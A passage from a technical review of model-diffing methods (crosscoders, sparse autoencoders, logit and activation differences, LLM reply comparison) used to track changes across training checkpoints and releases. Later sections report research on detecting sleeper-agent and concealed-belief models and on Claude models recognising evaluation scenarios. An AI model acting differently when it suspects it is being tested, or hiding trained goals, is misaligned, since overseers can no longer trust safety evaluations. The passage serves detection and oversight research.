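In symbols, with $a^c(x)$ for checkpoint $c$'s activations on token $x$, $E^c$ and $D^c$ for its encoder and decoder, and $\sigma$ for the step that removes weak entries:

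$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E^c a^c(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^c(x) = D^c f(x) + b^c$$

The basic version of the loss is

$$\sum_c \|a^c(x) - \hat a^c(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|D^c_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the length of the vector that each feature $i$ adds at each checkpoint. It has to include the length of the decoder vector, $\|D^c_i\|$, because training could otherwise make the penalty tiny by shrinking the code and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. If a concept doesn't exist at some checkpoint, a decoder vector there adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks it towards zero. Plotting the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors against training step therefore shows when the feature appeared and whether it lasted.

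### One feature at two versions

Suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 0.1 at the January version of a model and 0.9 at the February version. On a token where the shared code gives the feature a value of 5, it adds a vector of length 0.5 to the rebuilt January activations and one of length 4.5 to the February ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* defines the relative decoder norm as the newer length divided by the sum of the two:

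$$\frac{0.9}{0.1 + 0.9} = 0.90$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a different formula under much the same name:

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{0.9 - 0.1}{0.9}\right) = 0.94$$

They compared a base model with its chat-tuned descendant and sorted features by this number. Features from 0.9 to 1 belong only to the newer model, those from 0 to 0.1 only to the older one, and those from 0.4 to 0.6 to both. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. To reach 0.9, the newer vector must be nine times as long as the older one under the first formula and five times as long under the second. Our feature is therefore exactly at the cut-off under the first formula and clearly new under the second, so a report should state the formula along with the cut-offs.

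The label "new" is also misleading, because the January model already had the feature at about a ninth of the strength. Features between the cut-offs, such as one that has doubled in strength, get no label. For more than two versions, it is simpler to plot the lengths.

An overall change in activation size can distort these numbers. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in the chat model, which shifted the whole distribution of scores towards "new". If every activation grew by 50 per cent, an unchanged feature would score 0.67 on their formula and no longer be classed as shared. Rescaling each version's activations to the same average size before training the crosscoder removes most of this effect.

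### What crosscoders have shown about pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, from random initialization to the final step, 143,000. They used activations from a middle layer of the 160-million-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models, collected over 800 million tokens of text. They took 20 of the 32 checkpoints from before step 10,000 to capture early changes in more detail.

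Most features fell into two groups. Some were present in the random weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. Features that respond to the preceding token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. For 100 randomly chosen features, a language model's rating of their complexity correlated only moderately (0.31) with when they peaked.

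Once formed, most features were present in over 60 per cent of the checkpoints. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in 21 of the 32, or 66 per cent, so these lifetimes are close to the maximum. Wilam found that the neurons carrying a function kept changing throughout OpenCoder's training. Both results may be right, because a direction in a layer's activations can persist while different neurons write to it at different times.

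Around step 1,000, most features' decoder vectors rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and they kept rotating slowly afterwards. The crosscoder could still follow the features because it identifies each one by the tokens on which it fires, and the feature's decoder vector can differ at every checkpoint.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether decoder length measures how strongly a checkpoint represents a concept. For each feature of a small crosscoder, they trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's activations to predict when the feature fires. The classifier's error tended to be lower where the decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports using decoder length as a measure of how strongly a concept is represented, at least for the 6,144 features in that crosscoder.

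*Crosscoding Through Time* covers fewer checkpoints but connects features to a task. The researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each. They chose the checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy on subject–verb agreement and for shifts in the activations across the whole run. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the last being the finished model.

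Their main measure uses causal effect instead of decoder length. For each checkpoint, they estimate how much worse the model would be at choosing the right verb if a feature were set to zero. The relative indirect effect is the absolute value of one checkpoint's estimate divided by the sum of the absolute values over all checkpoints. A feature that detects nouns made from verbs scored 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82 across Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered mostly at the last checkpoint. A feature that detects the word fragment "ans", as in "vans", scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15.

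This fits their general finding that early checkpoints rely on detectors for particular tokens and later ones on detectors for grammatical classes. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, detectors for single languages were replaced by ones shared across languages. Features also kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. The measure ignores signs, however, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at the next would score 0.5 at both, the same as a feature whose effect had not changed.

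Indirect effects are also harder to interpret at early checkpoints because they pass through the model's own output. A language model's last matrix, the readout, turns the final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this matrix develops on its own schedule. On simple agreement sentences in Pythia-6.9B, a linear classifier could read the subject's number from the activations almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The readout reorganised between about steps 512 and 1,600. At 2 million tokens a step, that period falls between the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens in *Crosscoding Through Time*. Some features that seem to gain importance between those two checkpoints may simply have become visible in the output.

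He and colleagues tracked the readout with a crosscoder trained on weights instead of activations. Its input is each token's row of the readout matrix at 32 checkpoints, including the last, so it needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary. Across three sizes of Pythia and OLMo-2-7B, the dictionaries explained 81 to 92 per cent of the variance in the rows, using about 1 to 2 per cent of their features per row.

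Their results show that a feature's history depends heavily on which checkpoints the analyst includes. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24 per cent of features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers left out everything before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 per cent, partly because the features present near initialisation were no longer in the data. The labels also depend on dividing each feature's lengths by its own maximum, so if a feature in a live model grows tenfold next month, its earlier, steady values will be rescaled to about a tenth. The timing of the overall reorganisation was far more stable. It fell in the same interval in 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries and in the next interval over in the other.

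The timing of features within a run also depends on the training recipe. In small models that the researchers trained themselves, raising only the readout's learning rate from 0.25 to 4 times its normal value moved the median feature's peak from step 128 to step 32, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

### Features that only look new

The relative decoder norm can make a feature seem specific to one model when it isn't, which matters a great deal to someone checking a new release. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. It found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were not specific to it. The researchers identified two causes of these errors.

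They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose there is a single token and the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is 1. If a concept's true contribution to an activation has length $a$ and the crosscoder rebuilds it with length $c$, the loss is $(a-c)^2 + c$, which is lowest at $c = a - 1/2$. Suppose the concept has length 0.5 in the old model and 1.0 in the new one. The crosscoder then rebuilds it with length zero in the old model and 0.5 in the new one. The relative decoder norm is 1.0, even though the old model already had the concept at half the new model's strength.

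The second cause, latent decoupling, occurs when both models have a concept but the crosscoder represents it with a separate feature for each. The penalty does not favor one shared feature over two separate ones. If the decoder vectors have length 1 in both models, a shared feature with code $f$ adds $2f$ to the penalty, the same total as two separate features that add $f$ each. One of the separate features then looks lost and the other looks new. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

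To detect both errors they use a check called latent scaling. For a supposedly new feature with code $f$ and decoder vector $d$ in the new model, it finds the multiple of the feature that best fits the old model's activations:

$$\beta_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\, d \cdot a^{\text{old}}(x)}{\sum_x f(x)^2\, \|d\|^2}$$

The same formula with the new model's activations gives $\beta_{\text{new}}$. The ratio $\beta_{\text{old}}/\beta_{\text{new}}$ is near zero for a truly new feature and near one for a feature that both models have equally. In the shrinkage example, the rebuilt vector has length 0.5, so $\beta_{\text{old}}$ is 1 and $\beta_{\text{new}}$ is 2. The ratio is therefore 0.5, which correctly reflects that the old model had the concept at half strength. The analyst can find which of the two causes is at work by applying the same fit separately to the reconstruction and to the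 reconstruction error. If the concept shows up in the old model's error, training has shrunk it away, and if it shows up in the reconstruction, other features have absorbed it.

The remedy is to enforce sparsity with BatchTopK, which drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, up to a fixed number per input on average. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak decoder vectors to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept, because the two halves take up two of the limited places. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most features that seemed new passed both tests.

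Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms reduced this distance by 50 per cent, while adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. With the L1 crosscoder, the features ranked highest did no better than those ranked lowest.

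*Crosscoding Through Time* uses the L1 penalty, so some of its checkpoint-specific features may be artefacts. The indirect effects it reports cannot rule this out, because a feature whose decoder vector has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint has no effect there by construction. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, which limits shrinkage, but it is about as steep as L1 for weak ones. Like L1, their penalty adds nothing extra when a concept is split into separate features for different checkpoints. They argue that training will still avoid splitting because it wastes space in the dictionary, and they saw it only rarely, among very active features.

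Because all versions share one code, the crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different tokens. This error has no remedy yet, and Minder and colleagues call it an open challenge. It is a serious problem for a model in continuous training, because a refusal feature that has stopped firing on some harmful requests would look like two different features.

### When the next version arrives

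All these studies had their full set of checkpoints before they trained a dictionary. A developer following a live model has a dictionary that covers versions 1 to $n$ when version $n+1$ arrives.

The most thorough response is to train a new crosscoder on all $n+1$ versions. Ge and colleagues note that memory and computation grow linearly with the number of checkpoints. Their largest crosscoder for the 160-million-weight model has 98,304 features, 768 activations per layer, and an encoder and a decoder for each of 32 checkpoints. It has about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the model, and every further version adds 151 million. They leave to future work a design that can add checkpoints one at a time.

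A sliding window keeps the crosscoder's size constant. For each release, the analyst trains a new crosscoder on, for example, the fixed anchor, the previous version and the new one. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that training on three checkpoints of a billion-weight model, at one layer, takes roughly 12 hours on one A100 GPU. If training time stays at 4 hours per checkpoint, fifty releases would take 600 GPU-hours with windows of three. Retraining on all versions after every release would take 5,100, including 200 for the fiftieth release alone.

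The other two options avoid training a new dictionary from scratch. The analyst can freeze the existing dictionary and run each new version's activations through it, or use a warm start, which continues training the previous version's dictionary on the new version's activations.

| | Cost of version 50 | Are feature numbers comparable with version 49's? | Can it show a new concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
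| Retrain on all versions | About 200 GPU-hours | No, each fit numbers features afresh | Yes |
| Window of three | About 12 GPU-hours | No, the analyst must match them | Yes |
| Frozen dictionary | Only running the model | Yes | No, it appears only as reconstruction error |
| Warm start | A few per cent of training the first dictionary | Yes, but a number can change its meaning | Yes, if training continues long enough |

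He and colleagues offer a low-compute way to use fewer checkpoints. They rebuilt the readout at checkpoints the dictionary had not been trained on by interpolating between the encoders and decoders of the checkpoints on either side. In Pythia-160M, the variance explained at eight such checkpoints was within 0.011 of the best the dictionary could achieve. A developer could therefore train on every third or fourth release and interpolate the rest, except the newest, which has no later neighbour. The method also failed in Pythia-1B on both sides of an abnormal checkpoint at step 116,000, so one faulty checkpoint can spoil the estimates around it.

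Retraining on every checkpoint is practical for the readout, though this covers only one matrix. Fitting all 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B took up to 12 GPU-hours, about the same as training a single activation crosscoder on three checkpoints, because the input is about 50,000 vocabulary rows per checkpoint rather than hundreds of millions of tokens.

### Matching features between dictionaries

With a sliding window, feature 412 in March's crosscoder is unrelated to feature 412 in April's, and may have no counterpart there at all. Dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds learn partly different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) covers five kinds of sparse autoencoder and finds that individual features are unstable across seeds while the subspaces they span are reproducible. This favours comparing groups of related features over single ones.

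An analyst therefore needs a noise unit for dictionaries as well as for models. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries with three seeds and kept the training data, its order and all other settings the same, so any difference came from the seed. Someone tracking a live model can do this for one window and use the share of features with no match across seeds as the noise unit when matching features between the March and April windows.

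The next decision is what counts as the same feature. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate dictionary at each of seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched the features afterwards. They correlated the activations of every feature in one dictionary with those of every feature in the next, using 20,000 fixed token positions. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and rejected any pair below 0.5. They counted features without a partner as born or dead.

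They found about 50 features in each model that kept their partners through at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation. At step 1,000, these features already had firing patterns similar to their final ones, but their directions were still close to random. Selecting features for stable firing partly guarantees the similarity in firing patterns. But Ge and colleagues saw the same early rotation of directions with a different method, so matching by firing pattern is probably safer than matching by direction.

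The stable features also seem to matter for the model's performance. Removing all 51 of them at once from the smaller model raised the loss by 0.90 nats, while removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57. The confidence intervals for these two results overlap, but the gap was clear in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

Stecher and colleagues link matches into chains from one checkpoint to the next, which is risky over many versions. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred activation patterns, and these angles can add up. If every link has a correlation of 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, the first and last patterns are guaranteed a correlation of only 0.62 after two links and 0.22 after three. If every link has a correlation of 0.5, two links can lose the original pattern completely. Keeping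 the anchor in every window avoids this, because the analyst can match each new window's features directly to the anchor's.

### Freezing the dictionary

A frozen dictionary takes almost no compute per version, and its features keep the same numbering. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a small one as a baseline in studying models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 256-feature autoencoder only on the original model's activations, which took a few seconds. At every later checkpoint, they averaged the activations over the same 115 neutral prompts, passed the average through the frozen autoencoder and measured how far the resulting code had moved. They divided this distance by the size of the original activations, which makes different models comparable but doesn't correct for activations that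 grow during training.

When a feature rotates between checkpoints, a frozen dictionary gives a lower reading for it even though the concept is as strong as before. A fixed direction picks up 87 per cent of the original strength after a rotation of 30 degrees, and half after 60 degrees. If the reading falls below the feature's threshold, it becomes zero and the feature looks lost. A frozen dictionary is therefore useless early in pretraining, when features turn by nearly 90 degrees. He and colleagues saw the same failure in reverse for the readout, where a dictionary trained only on the last checkpoint fitted that one well but failed on early ones.

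A new concept is harder to notice because the dictionary has no feature for it. It ends up in the reconstruction error, but the average error hides rare concepts. Suppose the dictionary explains 90 per cent of the variance, and a new concept fires on one token in 10,000, where it adds as much squared length as a typical activation has in total. The share explained falls from 90 to 89.99 per cent, too small a change to notice, but the error on the tokens where the concept fires rises elevenfold. It is therefore better to rank the tokens in the probe set by how much their error has grown since the anchor, and read the top few hundred, than to monitor the average.

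This works only if the probe set contains text that triggers the new concept, so it should include prompts for behaviour the developer worries about, even if the current model shows none of it. The crosscoder's reconstruction error can also strongly affect behaviour. When Minder and colleagues swapped the chat model's reconstruction error into the base model, it closed slightly more of the gap between the two models over full responses than all of the crosscoder's features did.

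Latent scaling could keep a frozen dictionary useful for longer. Applied to version $n+1$, it finds the multiple of each old feature that best fits the new activations, without passing them through the old encoder and its thresholds. One could also fit a new decoder vector for each feature to the new activations, keeping the codes from the old versions. This would track a feature's rotation, which a single multiple cannot do. Minder and colleagues suggest testing latent scaling on other kinds of dictionary, but none of these studies has tried it on successive versions of a model still in training.

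### Starting from the previous dictionary

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method designed to run alongside training. It trains a sparse autoencoder from scratch on the first checkpoint. For each later checkpoint, it starts from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder and trains it briefly on the new activations. On Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens, the next four needed 5 million each, and all later ones needed 15 million each. The last autoencoder behaved much like one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint.

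The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that one training step changes them by at most the learning rate times two constants, under assumptions that real training may not meet. Over 1,000 steps, that bound is 1,000 times as large, so it guarantees little when saves are far apart or the learning rate is high. If an unannealed checkpoint has bounced to the other side of the loss valley, part of the brief training goes into adjusting to that change.

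Early features might also fill the dictionary, leaving no room for later ones. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall pattern of feature formation. With a live model, an analyst could run the procedure backwards from the newest version to the anchor and check whether the two passes agree on particular features.

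In SAE-Track, a feature keeps its number across checkpoints, but its meaning can change. Among 256 sampled features, some stayed tied to one token throughout, some went from noise to a clear concept, and others switched from one meaning to another. One feature fired at first on every use of the word "firm" and by the end only when the word meant a company. In a GPT-2 replica, one of the models tested, all activations became nearly parallel for a short time early in training, which disrupted the tracking at that point. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for study, not for enforcing strict tracking.

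SAE-Track's measures also use the final checkpoint. It defines a feature by the 25 tokens that activate it most strongly at the end of training, and measures the feature's drift as the angle between its current and final directions. On an open-ended run, the anchor could replace the final checkpoint, but features that formed after the anchor would be undefined until the analyst moved it. Because SAE-Track's decoder vectors all have length one, their lengths can't show whether a feature is growing or fading, so the analyst has to measure the feature's activations on the probe set instead.

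Anthropic's stage-wise model diffing, from 2024, separates the effect of a changed model from that of changed text. The researchers took a dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary text, and continued training it in stages, switching either the model or the text at each stage. They did this in both orders and looked for features whose directions changed whenever the model did. They tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Features that changed strongly in response to both the model and the text were often relevant to the sleeper behaviour, and the main results also held for crosscoders in a model with 33 million weights. A developer whose new release comes with a new data mix therefore has reason to update the dictionary in two steps, first on the new version with the old text and then on the new text.

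A warm start can also help when an analyst retrains a full crosscoder. The analyst can initialize the old versions' matrices from the previous fit and the matrices for version $n+1$ from a copy of version $n$'s. Ge and colleagues already start all their checkpoints from identical matrices, so this would be a small change to their procedure. Most features would probably keep the same index, but as with SAE-Track, the analyst would have to check that they had also kept the same meaning.

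## Comparing successive releases by simpler means

Training a new dictionary for each release is often more work than a small update justifies, and outside testers who can only send prompts to a model cannot do it. Several simpler methods need no jointly trained dictionary. Some compare two versions using only their replies, while others need their weights.

### Asking a language model what changed

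The most direct way to compare two releases is to give both the same prompts and ask another language model how the replies differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tests a pipeline that does this.

1. Send 1,000 prompts to both versions. Theirs came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Show each pair of replies to a language model and have it list the differences.
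3. Replace the versions' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same topic, and cluster the descriptions by meaning.
4. Have the language model summarise each cluster as one hypothesis, such as "gives short answers". Attribute it to the version that most descriptions in the cluster named, and drop the cluster if that majority is below 65 per cent.
5. Have a judge, also a language model, decide for each pair of replies which one shows the behaviour more, or neither. The judge doesn't know which version the hypothesis names.

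They compared this with a method that passes both versions' replies through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that fire in a larger share of one version's replies. This method needs only the replies, so it also works without the versions' weights.

To grade the hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues used 500 fresh prompts. The frequency $f$ of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the judge picks one of the versions. Its accuracy $a$ is the share of those picks that match the version the hypothesis names. Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to

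$$f\,(2a-1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10 per cent of prompts, always in the predicted version, scores 0.1. So does one that appears on every prompt but that the judge attributes to the predicted version only 55 per cent of the time. A rare safety failure and a slight drift in tone could therefore get the same score, so the researchers report separately how often a behaviour appears and how often the judge attributes it to the predicted version. Three language models also rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting it would be if true and for how abstract it is. The last metric, the acceptance rate, is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the original prompts.

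Kempf and colleagues applied both methods to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found undocumented differences. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable version's prose was more continuous and conversational. The researchers then counted Markdown tables in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's outputs and 13.9 per cent of the preview's, and equations in 5.2 and 11.1 per cent.

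The language-model method's hypothesis about tables had a frequency of 11.4 per cent, close to the gap in the counts, and an accuracy of 96.5 per cent. On 500 prompts, that is 57 picks, 55 of them correct. The autoencoder method described the same change as more pipe and hyphen characters, which is correct but less useful. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the two methods are about equally good overall and that the language-model method gives more abstract descriptions.

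Averaged over all the Gemini hypotheses, accuracy was only 63 per cent for the language-model method and 72 per cent for the autoencoder method. Both methods scored above 87 per cent when one of the two versions was a deliberately altered fine-tune. Ordinary releases seem to differ more subtly, and the clearest difference here was trivial (all three raters gave the table hypothesis the lowest score for interest). Kempf and colleagues don't report a noise unit for the pipeline, so anyone using it to track a model should first run it on two sets of replies from the same version.

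### What the replies leave out

One of the altered models was a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, though both detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, which were shorter and more repetitive replies. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the assumption showed up when they asked the model what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of their 1,000 prompts gave it much chance to appear, and on those 57 the fine-tuned model's replies assumed a female user no more often than the original's.

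Rare behaviours are easy to miss even when they are blatant. Suppose a behaviour needs five descriptions to form a cluster, and the language model detects every instance. If the behaviour appears on 1 per cent of prompts, 1,000 prompts have a 97 per cent chance of yielding at least five instances. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 0.4 per cent. Targeted prompts help only with behaviours that somebody already suspects.

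No set of prompts will reveal a change that doesn't affect the replies. These methods would miss most of the neuron turnover in OpenCoder, as well as any safeguard that has weakened but not yet failed.

### Reading the scores behind the replies

A model's logits, the raw scores it gives every token in its vocabulary before choosing one, contain much more information than its reply. Kempf and colleagues looked for positions where the two Gemini versions' predictions differed most, but found mainly differences in formatting, such as whether equations were wrapped in single or double dollar signs.

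Kocher, West and colleagues had more success with fine-tuned models in *Diff Mining* (2026). They run both versions on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. At every position they subtract the old version's logits from the new one's and record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. Then they count how often each token was recorded. A model fine-tuned on invented facts about baking gives "cake" a higher logit even in text unrelated to baking, so the word is recorded often.

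Kocher and colleagues' hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The most frequent tokens, including "Kotlin" and "chocolate", matched at least a third of the beliefs. The choice of text matters, since a belief about colour words in Spanish replies showed up when they used Spanish or multilingual passages. They had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, whereas someone examining a real update would have only the tokens.

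The procedure uses 30,000 positions per version, while a crosscoder uses hundreds of millions of tokens. The two versions must share a tokenizer. For unannealed checkpoints, the analyst should also run the procedure on two short continuations of the same checkpoint and ignore tokens that rise just as often in that comparison.

### Average activation differences and the objection to them

With access to the weights, an analyst can subtract activations instead of logits. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) average the difference at a middle layer over 10,000 ordinary web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They interpret each average either by inserting it into a short prompt to see which tokens the model predicts, or by adding it to the model's activations while the model writes, which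 pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

They tried this on 33 models fine-tuned from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask each pair of models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39 per cent, even with fifty questions.

The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that the trace may be a form of overfitting. Every document in such a fine-tuning set is about the same thing, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. The loss rose on the fine-tuning text in all three models, and in two of them it fell on ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting.

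A simple model shows why this matters for a routine update. Suppose an update shifts the activations by $b$ on all text, and by a further $c$ on the fraction $p$ of texts where the new material is relevant. The average shift is

$$b + pc$$

Narrow training makes $b$ large. Mixing in ordinary text penalises a constant bias, so $b$ shrinks and the average is mostly $pc$. If one text in a thousand is relevant, the average contains only a thousandth of the change that matters.

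The experiments support this. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the general topic. The models also absorbed the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces faded partly because the models had learned less. Ordinary chat fine-tuning left little or no trace.

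A small update on mixed data, such as CodeBot's daily adjustments to thousands of users, is therefore close to the worst case for this method. Finding no topic in the average difference is weak evidence that nothing changed, while a clear topic probably means the developer trained on a narrow batch without enough other data. The trace of narrow training can also dominate larger changes. When the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, the agent identified the narrow topic about as well as before. An analyst might see only the patch in a release that combines months of broad training with a narrow last-minute patch.

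Diff Mining holds up better when new text is mixed with ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens with it at every ratio up to two parts ordinary text to one part new, but a routine update may contain a much smaller share of new text.

### One autoencoder for several checkpoints of Claude

Anthropic has compared internal features across training checkpoints in its system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a release. The most detailed comparison is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* from September 2025. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on a checkpoint from post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. For each of several sets of prompts, they then ranked the features by how much their average activation had changed between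 an early checkpoint and the final model.

Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among the ten that rose most on tests built to tempt the model into misbehaving. For one set of tests, Anthropic measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about being tested could not explain the rise. Features barely changed on pretraining documents and changed a lot on random chat questions, though mostly in ways related to conversation formatting.

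Anthropic then tested whether the features mattered. One check exaggerated the difference between two versions by sampling from

$$z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

where $z$ stands for the logits and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old version, the exaggerated model called scenarios out as tests more often, and often earlier. In another check, suppressing features and other directions linked to recognising tests made the model more willing to go along with harmful requests, though never more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The link was weak in the model's unaltered behaviour, where the features predicted bad behaviour only slightly better than chance.

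Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part of the improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety scores, but not all of it, and still judged the model very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic responded to the finding by removing categories of training data and environments that it suspected of making the problem worse, and judged this partly effective. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.5 and found that it mentioned being tested in 17.1 per cent of runs with reasoning, compared with 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

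The same feature comparison gave a less clear result on Opus 4.5. Features for storytelling rose on three misalignment tests, perhaps because the model was treating the scenarios as stories, but Anthropic said the significance was unclear. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic found no particularly concerning pattern. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy rose on honesty tests, as intended, and features for AIs in science fiction fell on misalignment tests. But the underlying problem returned with Claude Sonnet 5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

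For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic learned that the rise in the listed features mattered by intervening on them and measuring behaviour. Without that step, the Opus 4.5 list is hard to interpret. Comparing more checkpoints can help locate the cause of a change. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* tracked 43 features across three training stages of a model that Anthropic had trained to deceive. The features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after adversarial training, not after the earlier training to exploit its reward.

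### Choosing a method for one update

| Method | Needs | Work for one update | What it is most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | Access to both versions | Up to about 1 million generated tokens per version, plus the judge | Rare or unspoken changes |
| Comparing logits | Full logits, same tokenizer | 30,000 positions per version | Changes that the chosen text does not trigger |
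| Average activation difference | Weights | 50,000 positions per version | Changes from mixed data |
| Existing autoencoder | Weights and a dictionary that still fits | Running the probe set | Concepts newer than the dictionary |
| New crosscoder | Weights | About 12 GPU-hours for three checkpoints of a billion-weight model, at one layer | Old concepts that now fire on different tokens |

Comparing replies and logits takes so little work that a developer can do both for every update. If an autoencoder exists, it is also worth running each time on the safety-related part of the probe set, even when the replies look unchanged, because it would be the only one of these checks to show a change that the model doesn't express. The average activation difference is worth adding when part of the new data was narrow or of unknown origin, but finding nothing with it is only weak evidence that nothing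 changed.

A crosscoder is worth training in three situations. The first is when the existing autoencoder's reconstruction error has risen by more than its noise unit, so its readings are no longer reliable. The second is when a simpler method has found a change that could affect the decision to ship and the existing features don't explain it. The third is when the new release has a different architecture, which rules out subtracting activations or reusing the old autoencoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to such pairs. For a small update that meets none of these conditions, the computing time would be better used to measure the old version a second time.

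## Deciding that a stage has begun or ended

Two releases can differ in many ways and still belong to the same stage. A stage is a stretch of training between two boundaries, so anyone who announces a new stage needs to state a rule for placing the boundaries. Researchers use at least four kinds of rule.

The strictest criterion for a stage boundary is the phase transition of singular learning theory, in which the posterior shifts from one region of weights to another. Researchers can check for this directly only in very small models, so Hoogland and colleagues use plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC) curve as a practical substitute.

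Much of the wider literature looks for a jump in some score. In the standard example, which Kendiukhov reviews, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Dating a jump this way requires a threshold, and a badly chosen one can give the wrong date. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first dated a jump to the point where a score reached half its maximum over the run. A late outlier in one model distorted the maximum, so Howe switched to a fixed criterion of 2 nats at two consecutive checks. In an open-ended run, every new record score would change all the dates that depend on the maximum.

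Other rules use statistics of features or weights. Xu and colleagues divide training into three phases according to when features that track single tokens give way to features that track concepts. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) ranks singular values, which measure the strength of different directions, and counts a phase transition whenever the widest gap between neighboring values changes position. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the widest gap moved from third to second position when the training data changed at step 17,800. By this definition, a developer can cause a phase transition by changing the data.

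### The free energy formula

The LLC enters the theory through Watanabe's free energy formula. A region's free energy is minus the logarithm of the posterior weight it collects, before normalisation, so the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. For a region around a local minimum $w^*$ with LLC $\lambda$ and multiplicity $m$, after $n$ independent examples, the formula is

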